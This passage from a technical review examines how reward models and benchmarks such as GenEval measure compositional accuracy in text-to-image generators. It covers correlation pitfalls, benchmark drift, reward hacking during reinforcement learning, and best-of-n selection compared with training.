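The last row of the table shows that attractive pictures did not get much higher ratings in any category, so a reward could not have matched the ratings as well as it did by judging looks alone. A more likely shortcut is checking whether the named objects are present, especially since the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and four methods from the same period, when generators often left things out. When people checked pictures for a later benchmark, GenEval 2, they found only 55% of the requested objects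 in those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 99% in those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### A high correlation without any sense of binding

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures for "a red cube and a blue sphere". In 40, an object is missing, and people rate these 1 out of 5. Another 30 contain both objects but with the colours swapped, and get a 3. The last 30 match the prompt and get a 5. A scorer that detects only whether both objects are present gives 0 to the first 40 pictures and 1 to the other 60.

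The average rating is 2.8 and the average score is 0.6. The covariance is $0.3\times3+0.3\times5-0.6\times2.8=0.72$, and the standard deviations are 1.66 and 0.49, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

$$r=\frac{0.72}{1.66\times0.49}\approx 0.88.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.90. Both are higher than anything in the table above, but the scorer doesn't distinguish a correct picture from one with the colours swapped.

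A second scorer checks everything perfectly, giving 1 to the 30 correct pictures and 0 to the other 70. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.87, slightly lower than the blind scorer's, because it gives the same score to a picture with a swapped colour as to one with a missing object, while people rate them differently. A researcher who chose between the two by correlation would wrongly pick the blind scorer.

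The result also depends on the generator. If a better generator omits an object in only 4 pictures, swaps the colours in 48 and gets 48 right, the blind scorer's correlation falls to 0.51 and the perfect checker's rises to 0.94, even though neither scorer has changed. Correlations from Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore can't be carried over to current generators, and a score may have done well on the old pictures by detecting omissions that are now rare.

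A simple remedy is to compute the correlation only over pictures that contain all the requested objects. In the example, the blind scorer would give all 60 of those pictures the same score, so its scores would have no correlation with the human ratings.

### Scores that bunch near 1

A rank correlation also ignores how far apart the scores are. Kasaei and colleagues plotted the distributions and found that question-based scores often cluster near 1, while CLIPScore and HPS mostly stay between 0.25 and 0.5. Clustering near 1 makes it hard to separate a good picture from a slightly better one, and it is a problem because many of the pictures with those scores do not match their prompts.

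*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "A person hitting a hard drum that has sand on the drum". Sand should fly off the drum, and only one of five generators showed that. VQAScore gave the correct picture 0.909 but gave two of the wrong ones 0.954 and 0.967, so choosing the highest-scoring of the five would have returned a wrong picture. CLIPScore ranked the correct picture last.

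Hayes and colleagues had people mark generated pictures as right or wrong for prompts covering 27 kinds of mistake. They counted a VQAScore above 0.9 as a pass. On average, these results matched the human ratings 57.7% of the time. The match was highest, at 84%, for attaching colours to the right objects, and below 30% for long passages of written text. None of the five generators produced a correct picture in the long-text category, so over 70% of those failures must have scored above 0.9.

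Part of the problem may be that VQAScore gives the VLM the whole prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that for certain kinds of mistake, a VLM was more likely to approve a picture when it was given the prompt. Their method instead asks a targeted question, such as how many dogs there are, and has a language model compare the answer with the prompt. It agreed with people 67.4% of the time. They describe its performance on counting as near-human, but human raters marked every picture in that category wrong too, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would have agreed with them every time.

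### Old evaluators and better generators

When Ghosh and colleagues released GenEval in 2023, its detector rules agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images where the annotators were unanimous. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *GenEval 2* with eight generators and collected over 23,000 judgements. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority verdict counted.

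| Generator | Passed by people | Passed by GenEval | Gap | Gap from a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 8.9 | 12.8 |
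| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 17.7 | 14.7 |

The gap between GenEval scores and human ratings grew from almost nothing to 17.7 points, while papers in this field often report gains of 2 or 3 points. The ranking also changes, with human raters putting Gemini narrowly first and GenEval putting it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. When the generators worked from longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, human raters passed images from the best four 95% to 97% of the time, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement.

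Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They argue that new pictures look less and less like the photographs the detector was trained on. In one correct picture, the detector misidentified a toothbrush as a bird, probably because the toothbrush was in an unusual place.

That surely happens, but much of the gap would appear even if the detector made mistakes at the same rate as ever. Let $h$ be the share of pictures that people pass, and suppose the rules give the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of the correct pictures and on the same share of the incorrect ones. The gap is then

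$$h-\big[h(1-e)+(1-h)e\big]=e(2h-1).$$

Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when half the pictures are right, but when nearly all of them are right, almost every mistake is a wrong failure. The last column of the table sets $e$ to 0.17, the rate of disagreement at release, and its predictions are quite close to the real gaps. The prediction assumes that errors are equally common in both directions, which need not be true. The gaps for FLUX.1-dev and Gemini exceed it by 2 to 3 points, which may be the effect that Kamath and colleagues describe. Still, an evaluator good enough for weak generators can become misleading just because the generators improve.

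The same arithmetic, with a 17% error rate, puts the share of mistaken rejections at about 13% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 73% for Gemini. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval's detector had rejected, and it accepted 190 of them, or 83.7% of the rejections. A model made this judgement, but the share is about what one would expect for a strong generator. In the human study by Elfatairy and colleagues, where people passed only a third of the pictures, just 31 of 379 rejections by detector rules were wrong.

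GenEval's detector is nevertheless still in use. As recently as November 2026, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) used it to score generators.

The correlation between detector-based scores and human ratings has also nearly disappeared on newer pictures. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) had four people rate 500 pictures from six recent commercial generators, using only objects that the older detectors can recognise. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was −0.030 for GenEval and −0.016 for T2I-CompBench++'s own scores, both indistinguishable from zero. The four raters agreed well with each other, so noisy ratings don't explain the lack of correlation.

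Their own score, which uses a detector that accepts any object name, reached a correlation of 0.222 with average human ratings rounded to whole numbers, but 0.104 with the unrounded averages. The lower figure is safer because rounding discards information and should not double a correlation.

### A harder benchmark and a stricter average

Kamath and colleagues' GenEval 2 replaces GenEval's prompts with 800 new ones, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 "atoms". An atom is an object, attribute, number or relation in the prompt. Human raters judged that the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right, but got every atom right in only 35.8% of its pictures.

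The accompanying score, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question per atom and takes the probability $p_i$ of the right answer. It then averages these in one of two ways:

$$\text{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

Suppose the VLM gives a probability of 1 to six of the cube prompt's seven conditions, but only 0.05 to the condition that there are exactly two spheres. The arithmetic mean is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.65. A single failure lowers the geometric mean more, but 0.65 is still high for a wrong picture, and the effect shrinks as prompts include more conditions.

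Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL as the VLM, AUROC was 94.5% for the geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

50% is the wrong baseline for these high figures, because short prompts are much easier for generators. Averaged over the eight generators, people passed 43% of pictures for prompts with 3 atoms and 1% for those with 10. Given the pass rates at each length, a score based only on prompt length, with shorter prompts scoring higher, would reach an AUROC of about 79% if all the pictures are pooled. Prompt length doesn't help in selection and training, which compare pictures for the same prompt.

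Comparing the methods is more informative, since all of them could benefit from prompt length. Kamath and colleagues used three successive versions of Qwen's VLM as the judge. With VQAScore, each version agreed well with human ratings for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. With Soft-TIFA, agreement fell less, possibly because a question about one atom is easier to answer about an unfamiliar picture. Soft-TIFA underrates images for verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", where it gave recent generators an average of 31 out of 100 and people gave them 65.

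### Choices between two pictures

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested whether a reward can choose between two pictures for the same prompt, which ratings of single pictures don't show. The test used 1,000 pairs from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Hu and colleagues first removed the easy pairs, on which nine VLM judges almost all agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the pictures in each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear preference. Annotators agreed 95% of the time on the pairs that were left.

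| Scorer | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.1% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 3 points. Removing the easy pairs lowered every judge's accuracy, probably most for the judges used in the filtering, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Newer models can probably score above 74.4%.

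The judges predicted human choices less accurately when both pictures came from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.7% for pictures from different generators to 70.4% for pictures from the same one, and Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning normally compare pictures from one generator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for these methods.

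A judge that agrees imperfectly with human ratings can still help select better pictures. When GPT-5 chose among eight FLUX pictures for each prompt, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, another benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 73% to 79%. Among the judges that Hu and colleagues tried, those that predicted human choices better also selected better pictures, with correlations above 0.8.

### Where human agreement and minimal pairs part ways

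Strong general VLMs beat the older rewards both in correlation with human ratings and on tests with swapped captions. On colour, ImageReward did better than PickScore on both measures. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.58, against 0.26 for PickScore, and it passed 84% of the swapped-caption items, against 65%.

The evidence on position conflicts. HPS and ImageReward correlate with human ratings of 2D position at about 0.4, better than every question-based score except VQAScore. Yet ImageReward and HPSv2 did no better than chance when two pictures differed only in layout. Missing objects can explain both results. If a prompt asks for a cube to the left of a sphere and the picture has no sphere, people will rate it lower, and so will a reward that cannot distinguish left from right. Pairs that differ only in layout contain the same objects, so they are the better evidence on whether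 a reward responds to position.

Low agreement with people can also mislead, by making a judge seem worse at reading composition than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right layout in 95% of the pairs that differed in position, but predicted only 70.5% of human choices in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. It can evidently see where things are, but the annotators gave an overall preference, which can depend on written text, picture quality or details that the prompt leaves open. A judge may weigh these differently from the annotators without misreading the prompt. The gap is wider for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 97% on captions that differ only in position and 50.4% on human choices, though the second task was also harder because it required comparing two pictures at once.

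PickScore and Qwen2.5-VL-72B predicted human choices about equally well, at 58.6% and 59.1%. But on the pairs that differed in layout, PickScore was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 76%.

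## What generators learn from these rewards

Group-relative training doesn't use a reward's scores as they stand. For each prompt the generator makes a group of pictures, and the training procedure converts each picture's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training then makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and pictures with negative advantages less likely.

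Suppose four pictures for the cube prompt get rewards of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. The average is 0.3025 and $\sigma$ is 0.0043, so the first three pictures each have an advantage of about −0.58 and the fourth has +1.73. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages. After normalisation, a gap of 0.01 counts as much as the gap between a wrong picture and a right one under GenEval's rules.

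If the reward doesn't respond to composition, that 0.01 must come from something else, such as better lighting, and the generator learns it at full strength. Under an all-or-nothing rule, four wrong pictures all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. Continuous scores almost never tie, so one of four equally wrong pictures still scores highest.

### Tiny differences at full strength

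Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. They show that a gap in reward affects training in proportion to $1/\sigma$, so a gap of 0.01 counts twice as much when a group's scores have half the spread. HPSv2 and UnifiedReward often gave nearly identical scores to pictures in the same group. As training continued, pictures from the HPSv2 run became oversaturated and those from the UnifiedReward run became unnaturally dark, while UnifiedReward's score kept rising.

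But normalisation amplifies real differences as well as accidental ones. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, CLIP scored right captions only 0.008 higher than wrong ones on average. Dividing by a small $\sigma$ can turn a gap of that size into a large change in the generator, but the direction of that change depends on what the higher-scoring pictures have in common.

Suppose half the pictures in a large group are faithful, a faithful picture earns 0.5 points more than an unfaithful one, and the score for looks varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. This reward ranks only 64% of faithful and unfaithful pairs correctly, which is close to HPSv3's accuracy on layout. But the faithful pictures' advantages are still higher by 0.49 on average, so over thousands of groups the reward steadily pushes the generator towards faithful pictures. It also pushes the generator steadily,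 and more strongly, towards better looks. A reward with 50% accuracy, like PickScore on layout, pushes it only towards better looks.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards and tested the results on T2I-CompBench, which scores pictures automatically from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position (2D) | Depth (3D) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
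| No reward | 77.3 | 48.3 | 62.7 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 61.9 |
| HPSv2 | 78.2 | 51.6 | 66.1 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 78.4 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 26.9 | 40.8 | 61.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 78.3 | 55.1 | 67.4 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Pairwise win rates | 80.3 | 56.0 | 69.1 | 28.9 | 44.0 | 65.9 |

Training on HPSv2 improved attributes but worsened position, depth and number. This partly matches the caption tests, where HPSv2 did better than chance on swapped attributes but not on position. But a reward that can't distinguish left from right should leave position unchanged. The decline is probably a side effect of optimizing for the look that HPSv2 scores highly, with nothing in the reward to correct layouts that went wrong during training. Adding CLIP, which is also at chance on position, reversed most of the decline, perhaps only by slowing that optimization.

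Pramanik and colleagues found that this benchmark's automatic scores hardly correlate with human ratings of pictures from recent generators, so small differences in the table mean little. On a second benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the HPSv2 run's layout score also fell, from 71.8 to 67.9. Its attribute score, which had risen on the first benchmark, fell slightly on the second, from 67.8 to 66.6.

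The last row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy. A VLM compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This spreads the rewards between 0 and 1 and removes random noise in the scores, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, because a picture that always wins because of its lighting has a win rate of 1 however small its lead. The VLM in this run was also a different model from those used for the other rewards, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it chooses, so the gain may not come from the win rates.

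Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace reward hacking to different causes. They argue that prompts differ in the highest reward that any picture can reach, while common methods push every prompt towards the same constant $C$ by minimising

$$C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x).$$

The constant in this formula doesn't affect training, because its gradient is zero. Group-relative training also compares each picture only with others for the same prompt. Unequal ceilings could still matter indirectly, because when a generator is already close to the best reward for a prompt, its scores bunch together, $\sigma$ shrinks, and normalisation amplifies the remaining differences.

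Ba and colleagues also blame rewards that predict human choices poorly. When they trained a generator for 400 steps with CLIP as the only reward, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but its score on HPS, a preference reward, fell by 2.8%.

Generators exploited rewards before group-relative training existed. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used LLaVA, an early VLM, to reward pictures for showing the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA's score did respond to number, but either the animals or a written word could raise it.

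### Training on one reward and on several

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it using rewards from HPSv2, from the object detector Grounding DINO, from a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and from HPSv2 and the detector together. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, although the HPSv2 run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

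Training on each reward mostly raised scores of its own kind. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and an aesthetic score and lowered the detector's and the VLM's scores. Training on the detector or the VLM did the reverse. Three scores from outside these runs, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. Hong and colleagues take this mismatch as direct evidence of reward hacking. That is slightly too strong a conclusion, because the scores that fell are also imperfect proxies, and a drop in one doesn't prove that the pictures got worse.

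They also used two separate benchmarks, WISE and LMM4LMM. In WISE, GPT-4o judges how consistent a picture is with its prompt, while in LMM4LMM, fine-tuned models rate how well the picture matches the text. The table also includes T2I-R1, which combines four rewards.

| Trained on | WISE consistency, 1B | WISE consistency, 7B | LMM4LMM match, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.506 |
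| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.445 | 0.537 |
| VLM scorer | 0.321 | 0.442 | 0.542 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.537 |
| T2I-R1's rewards | 0.337 | 0.466 | 0.539 |

In the small model, consistency on WISE rose in every run, including the one trained only on HPSv2. This isn't good evidence of better composition, because WISE tests world knowledge with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which calls for mooncakes. A weak generator can improve on such prompts just by drawing recognisable objects. On LMM4LMM the HPSv2 run gained almost nothing, and in the larger model it fell below the untrained generator on WISE. The rewards meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt raised consistency in every comparison, though only slightly in the larger model.

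Ban and colleagues tested preference rewards by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on 10,000 prompts from users of a public comparison site. They measured faithfulness by having a VLM answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. Training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered faithfulness by about 14%. The 33% is hard to interpret because the zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary, whereas faithfulness has a real zero.

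HPSv3 had already lost some of its starting model's ability to judge composition, but it still did better than PickScore on layout. It also predicts human choices better on its own test set, so Ba and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong rewards doesn't explain its poor result. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare each trained generator with the untrained one on 1,000 new prompts and give a single verdict covering both faithfulness and quality.

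| Trained on | Wins against untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Wins against untrained FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.2% | 60.8% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| Mixture of four | 38.2% | 51.0% |

ImageReward alone won only 32.8% on Stable Diffusion, although it was the best of the older rewards at attribute binding. A reward's accuracy on composition tests therefore doesn't by itself predict its effect on a generator. PickScore, which is at chance on layout, did the least harm, lowering faithfulness by 1.1% on FLUX.1-dev.

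The mixture combined PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Mixing rewards can fail when their scales differ. If one reward varies by 1 point within a group and another by 0.05, the first determines almost all of the variation in their sum. Ban and colleagues balanced the weights to allow for differences in scale, so that is probably not the main problem here. They blame a bias towards looks that all four rewards share. Averaging several scores reduces errors that are independent of each other, but it does not reduce a shared bias.

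People also liked Stable Diffusion less after it was trained on the mixture. Ban and colleagues had people compare six versions of the generator indirectly, through a common opponent trained on PickScore and a checklist. The opponent won 55.9% of comparisons with the untrained generator, 63.0% with the HPSv3 version, 70.2% with the mixture version and 95.5% with the ImageReward version. It is unclear why the same mixture made Stable Diffusion worse but merely failed to improve FLUX.1-dev.

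### Broken pictures and unfaithful pictures

Some errors in these runs have little to do with composition. Hong and colleagues found warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head in pictures from all four of their main training set-ups. Such defects can appear even when a picture has the right objects, colours and layout.

They used 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts, to test whether rewards penalise such faults. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, as expected, since it can still detect a bent racket as a racket.

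Hong and colleagues' remedy is a separate reward for pictures without artefacts. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, provides the reward by answering a question that was refined automatically on about 200 examples. It chose the clean picture in 80% of the pairs. When they added this reward to five training set-ups for the small Janus-Pro model, the realism score given by GPT-4o rose by 0.103 on average, while the consistency score rose by only 0.013. This suggests that artefacts and inconsistency with the prompt are separate faults, since otherwise the two scores should have risen by similar amounts.

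Wang and colleagues' training run with UnifiedReward shows the same separation between visual quality and prompt following. Its images became unnaturally dark, while its overall prompt-following score rose from 61.3 to 63.6. Visual defects and prompt errors overlap when an artefact changes the content. A duplicated sphere, for example, is a visual defect that also makes the number of spheres wrong.

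### Short prompts and long ones

Rules that check composition directly have a different weakness, which is that a generator trained on them can become less accurate on long prompts. Tang and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev with a version trained on GenEval's rules. On TIIF-Bench, which has short and long forms of its prompts, accuracy on basic spatial relations rose from 0.769 to 0.851 for the short prompts but fell from 0.758 to 0.577 for the long ones. On UniGenBench++, accuracy on two-dimensional layout fell on both, from 0.766 to 0.726 for short prompts and from 0.819 to 0.445 for long ones.

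The damage went well beyond position. On DPG-Bench, another set of long prompts, the overall score fell from 82.9 to 57.0, and the score for showing the right things from 87.3 to 72.4. In the examples Tang and colleagues show, the trained generator leaves out candles and a tent, and draws maps and jackets floating in the air.

GenEval's rules score only what its short templates mention, so training did not reward the generator for keeping its ability to follow paragraph-length prompts. Tang and colleagues also point out that the detector makes mistakes when one object partly hides another, which could favour spread-out layouts. Their reward for position, trained on human-checked pairs, raised accuracy on the long TIIF-Bench prompts to 0.845. But those runs also used long training prompts, which might have prevented much of the damage even with detector rules.

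The skills from GenEval training carry over to prompts with similar wording. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with reinforcement learning on GenEval's rules. The new test prompts kept GenEval's wording but asked for harder combinations or for objects that GenEval's detector doesn't recognize. After training, the share of correct pictures rose from 67.1% to 92.8% for the new objects and from 27.2% to 54.6% for the harder combinations. The generator had evidently learned more than a list of objects, though it may have learned little about prompts worded differently.

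### A preference reward that improved counting

The strongest evidence that preference rewards can improve compositional generation comes from *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model learned only from people's choices, using about 1.4 million, mostly from the same collections that trained HPSv3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval scores rose in every category shown here after it was trained with this reward model.

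| | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

By contrast, the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 for another preference-trained version of the same generator, listed in a comparison table in *DiffusionNFT* (2025). This version was apparently trained on PickScore, and its PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.50.

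Reinforcement learning can make pictures easier for a detector to read, but this effect is too small to explain the rise in GenEval's counting score from 0.50 to 0.80. Bhatnagar found that a similar detector accepted 79% of the correct pictures selected from an untrained generator and 90% of those from one trained on GenEval's rules. A change of that size would raise a counting score of 0.50 to only about 0.57.

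Part of the improvement in binding may come from drawing everything the prompt names. A picture can't have a black kite and a green bear if the bear is missing. Before training, the binding score was two thirds of the two-object score. If that ratio had stayed the same, the rise in two-object success alone would have lifted binding from 0.52 to 0.62, which is over half the actual gain. For position, the same calculation gives 0.29, while the actual score was 0.37. These estimates are rough because they assume that objects go missing equally often in the different kinds of prompt. A general preference for complete, coherent pictures could produce this part of the gain without any sensitivity to how the words combine.

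The design of the reward may explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues built it from the generator's own network, minus the last three layers, instead of from CLIP or a VLM. A network that has learned to generate images from prompts might be better at representing number or binding than two separate encoders. Nobody has tested this reward on minimal pairs, though, and it predicts human choices slightly less accurately than HPSv3, scoring 74.0% on HPSv3's test set against 76.9%.

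The timing of the reward may also matter. Most reward models score only the finished picture, but this one can score the noisy intermediate stages, so the training compares six continuations at each denoising step. Bhatnagar's experiments suggest why scoring these stages could help with layout and the number of objects. On 33 prompts where GenEval training had helped a lot, having the trained generator run the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the untrained one finish the picture kept 89% of the improvement. When the untrained generator went first, only 30% remained. The early steps seem to largely determine the number and arrangement of objects, and a reward for the finished picture guides those steps only indirectly.

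How much training raised the score could also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used HPSv3 and PickScore as rewards in ordinary group-relative training for comparison. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by about 8%, compared with 33% in Ban and colleagues' run on the same generator. Training on PickScore raised the PickScore score by about 1%, compared with 5% in the *DiffusionNFT* table. The prompts differed, so these percentages are only loosely comparable.

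Results in the *DiffusionNFT* table suggest that PickScore and GenEval improve together while a model's pictures are poor, but can separate once the pictures are decent. Turning on guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, raises Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's PickScore from 20.51 to 22.34 and its GenEval from 0.24 to 0.63. Training then raised PickScore to 23.50, but GenEval fell. The small and large versions of Janus-Pro fit this pattern, since training on HPSv2 improved WISE consistency only in the weaker one.

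Zhang and colleagues report GenEval results only for their full method, not for their PickScore and HPSv3 runs, so we can't tell whether the new reward was responsible for the gain. They also don't name the prompts used in training, and the gain would be less surprising if those prompts were short like GenEval's. Su and colleagues provide better evidence that a reward's ability to judge composition matters. Their reward, which kept more of that ability, improved GenEval results more than HPSv3 did in both selection and training. Zhang and colleagues' result still shows that training on preferences alone need not damage composition.

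### Selection compared with training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and best-of-n selection can use the same kinds of score without any training. Bhatnagar compared the two on 398 prompts in GenEval's style. For best-of-n, the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated 16 pictures per prompt, and a VLM called InternVL3.5-8B picked one using VQAScore's yes-or-no question. For reinforcement learning, the version trained on GenEval's rules generated a single picture. In the table below, a picture counts as correct only if it passed both a set of detector rules and a check by a second VLM, which answered separate questions about the picture.

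| Source of the picture | Correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator, one picture | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, picked by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16, picked by CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Best of 16, picked by the VLM | 58.8% |
| Best of 16, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Trained generator, one picture | 68.0% |

The perfect picker finds a correct picture whenever the 16 include one, so selection could have gained 34 points. PickScore gained about 5 of these and the VLM about 18. Each lost the rest by passing over correct pictures that the generator had drawn. Since every picker chose from the same pictures, these losses directly measure how much selection would improve with a better grasp of composition.

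Three people then judged two pictures for each prompt, one picked by the VLM and one from the trained generator, without knowing which generator had made each. They found 70.4% of the picked pictures correct and 75.9% of the trained generator's, a difference of 5.5 points with an uncertainty interval of 0.8 to 10.3. A second check with new pictures found a difference of 6.5 points.

That average combines two very different results. On the 319 prompts that didn't ask for a position, selection was ahead by about 2 points in each check, which could be chance. On the 79 that did, the trained generator led by 37 and 39 points. Better selection wouldn't have closed this gap, because the untrained generator rarely draws an unusual layout and so often produces nothing correct to select. A person who looked through eight of its pictures for each position prompt found a correct one for only 52% of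 the prompts, while a single picture from the trained generator was correct for 92%.

Training partly makes the generator succeed more often on prompts it could already solve. With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained generator solved 20 prompts that the untrained one didn't, while the untrained one solved 3 that the trained one didn't. Given 1,024 attempts, the untrained generator solved 10 of the 20. Most of the prompts it still didn't solve combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza.

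In theory, a reward of 0 or 1 with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct picture by the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average factor of about six but large differences between prompts, with bigger gains where the untrained generator was weak. Group normalisation may contribute to this. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct picture has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

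A picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a right picture and 0 for a wrong one, a right picture's advantage is 1 when half the group is right and 4.8 when one picture in 24 is right, so training weights rare successes heavily. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies irrelevant differences in a continuous score, but it is useful when the reward checks the right thing.

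In practice, the choice between training the generator and picking from several pictures could depend on how much computing each takes. Picking from 16 pictures takes about 16 times the computing of making one. Training takes less computing overall after about 134,000 prompts for each 1,000 hours of training on one processor.

### A picker and a judge with the same blind spots

Without the human checks, the result would have depended on the choice of automatic judge. The table compares the judges' verdicts on the 796 pictures from the first check. In the last two columns, the first figure is for pictures the VLM picked, and the second is for pictures from the trained generator.

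| Judge | Best of 16 correct | Trained generator correct | Difference | Correct pictures passed | Wrong pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | | |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Detector rules | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |

The VLM judge recognised correct pictures equally well from both sources, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong pictures that another VLM had picked. That VLM had chosen each picture from a set of 16 as the most likely to match the prompt, so the remaining mistakes are the kind that a VLM tends to miss. For example, the judge accepted a picture of a mouse inside a bowl, although a person had marked the mouse as wrongly placed.

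People marked 29.6% of the selected pictures wrong, and passing 34.7% of those adds 10.3 points to the score for selection. The same kind of error adds only 4.5 points to the trained generator's score. The difference of nearly 6 points cancels the lead that the trained generator had in people's judgments.

The picker and the judge came from different model families, although the picker's language component was also a Qwen3 model. Bhatnagar tried two more VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, and they also passed the wrong picks. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on pictures that a similar model has selected.

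The detector rules erred in the other direction, for a similar reason. The trained generator had learned from a detector and a CLIP colour classifier, and a judge with the same colour classifier accepted more of its correct pictures. This unevenness was mostly on prompts with colours, where it reached about 21 points. Using a different colour classifier didn't remove it, so the shared classifier isn't the whole cause. GenEval's official rules, which already underrate strong generators, were uneven in the same way. On the prompts they can score, they put the trained generator 10 to 17 points ahead, while people put it 6 or 7 points ahead.

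The same problem could arise when a VLM is the reward in training. Reinforcement learning would favour pictures with mistakes that the VLM fails to detect, and scores from a related VLM would then show more progress than people see. Bhatnagar didn't test this case, since the trained generator had learned from rules, but training searches through far more than 16 pictures. Ban and colleagues' human votes are valuable because their faithfulness scores and head-to-head verdicts both came from VLMs.

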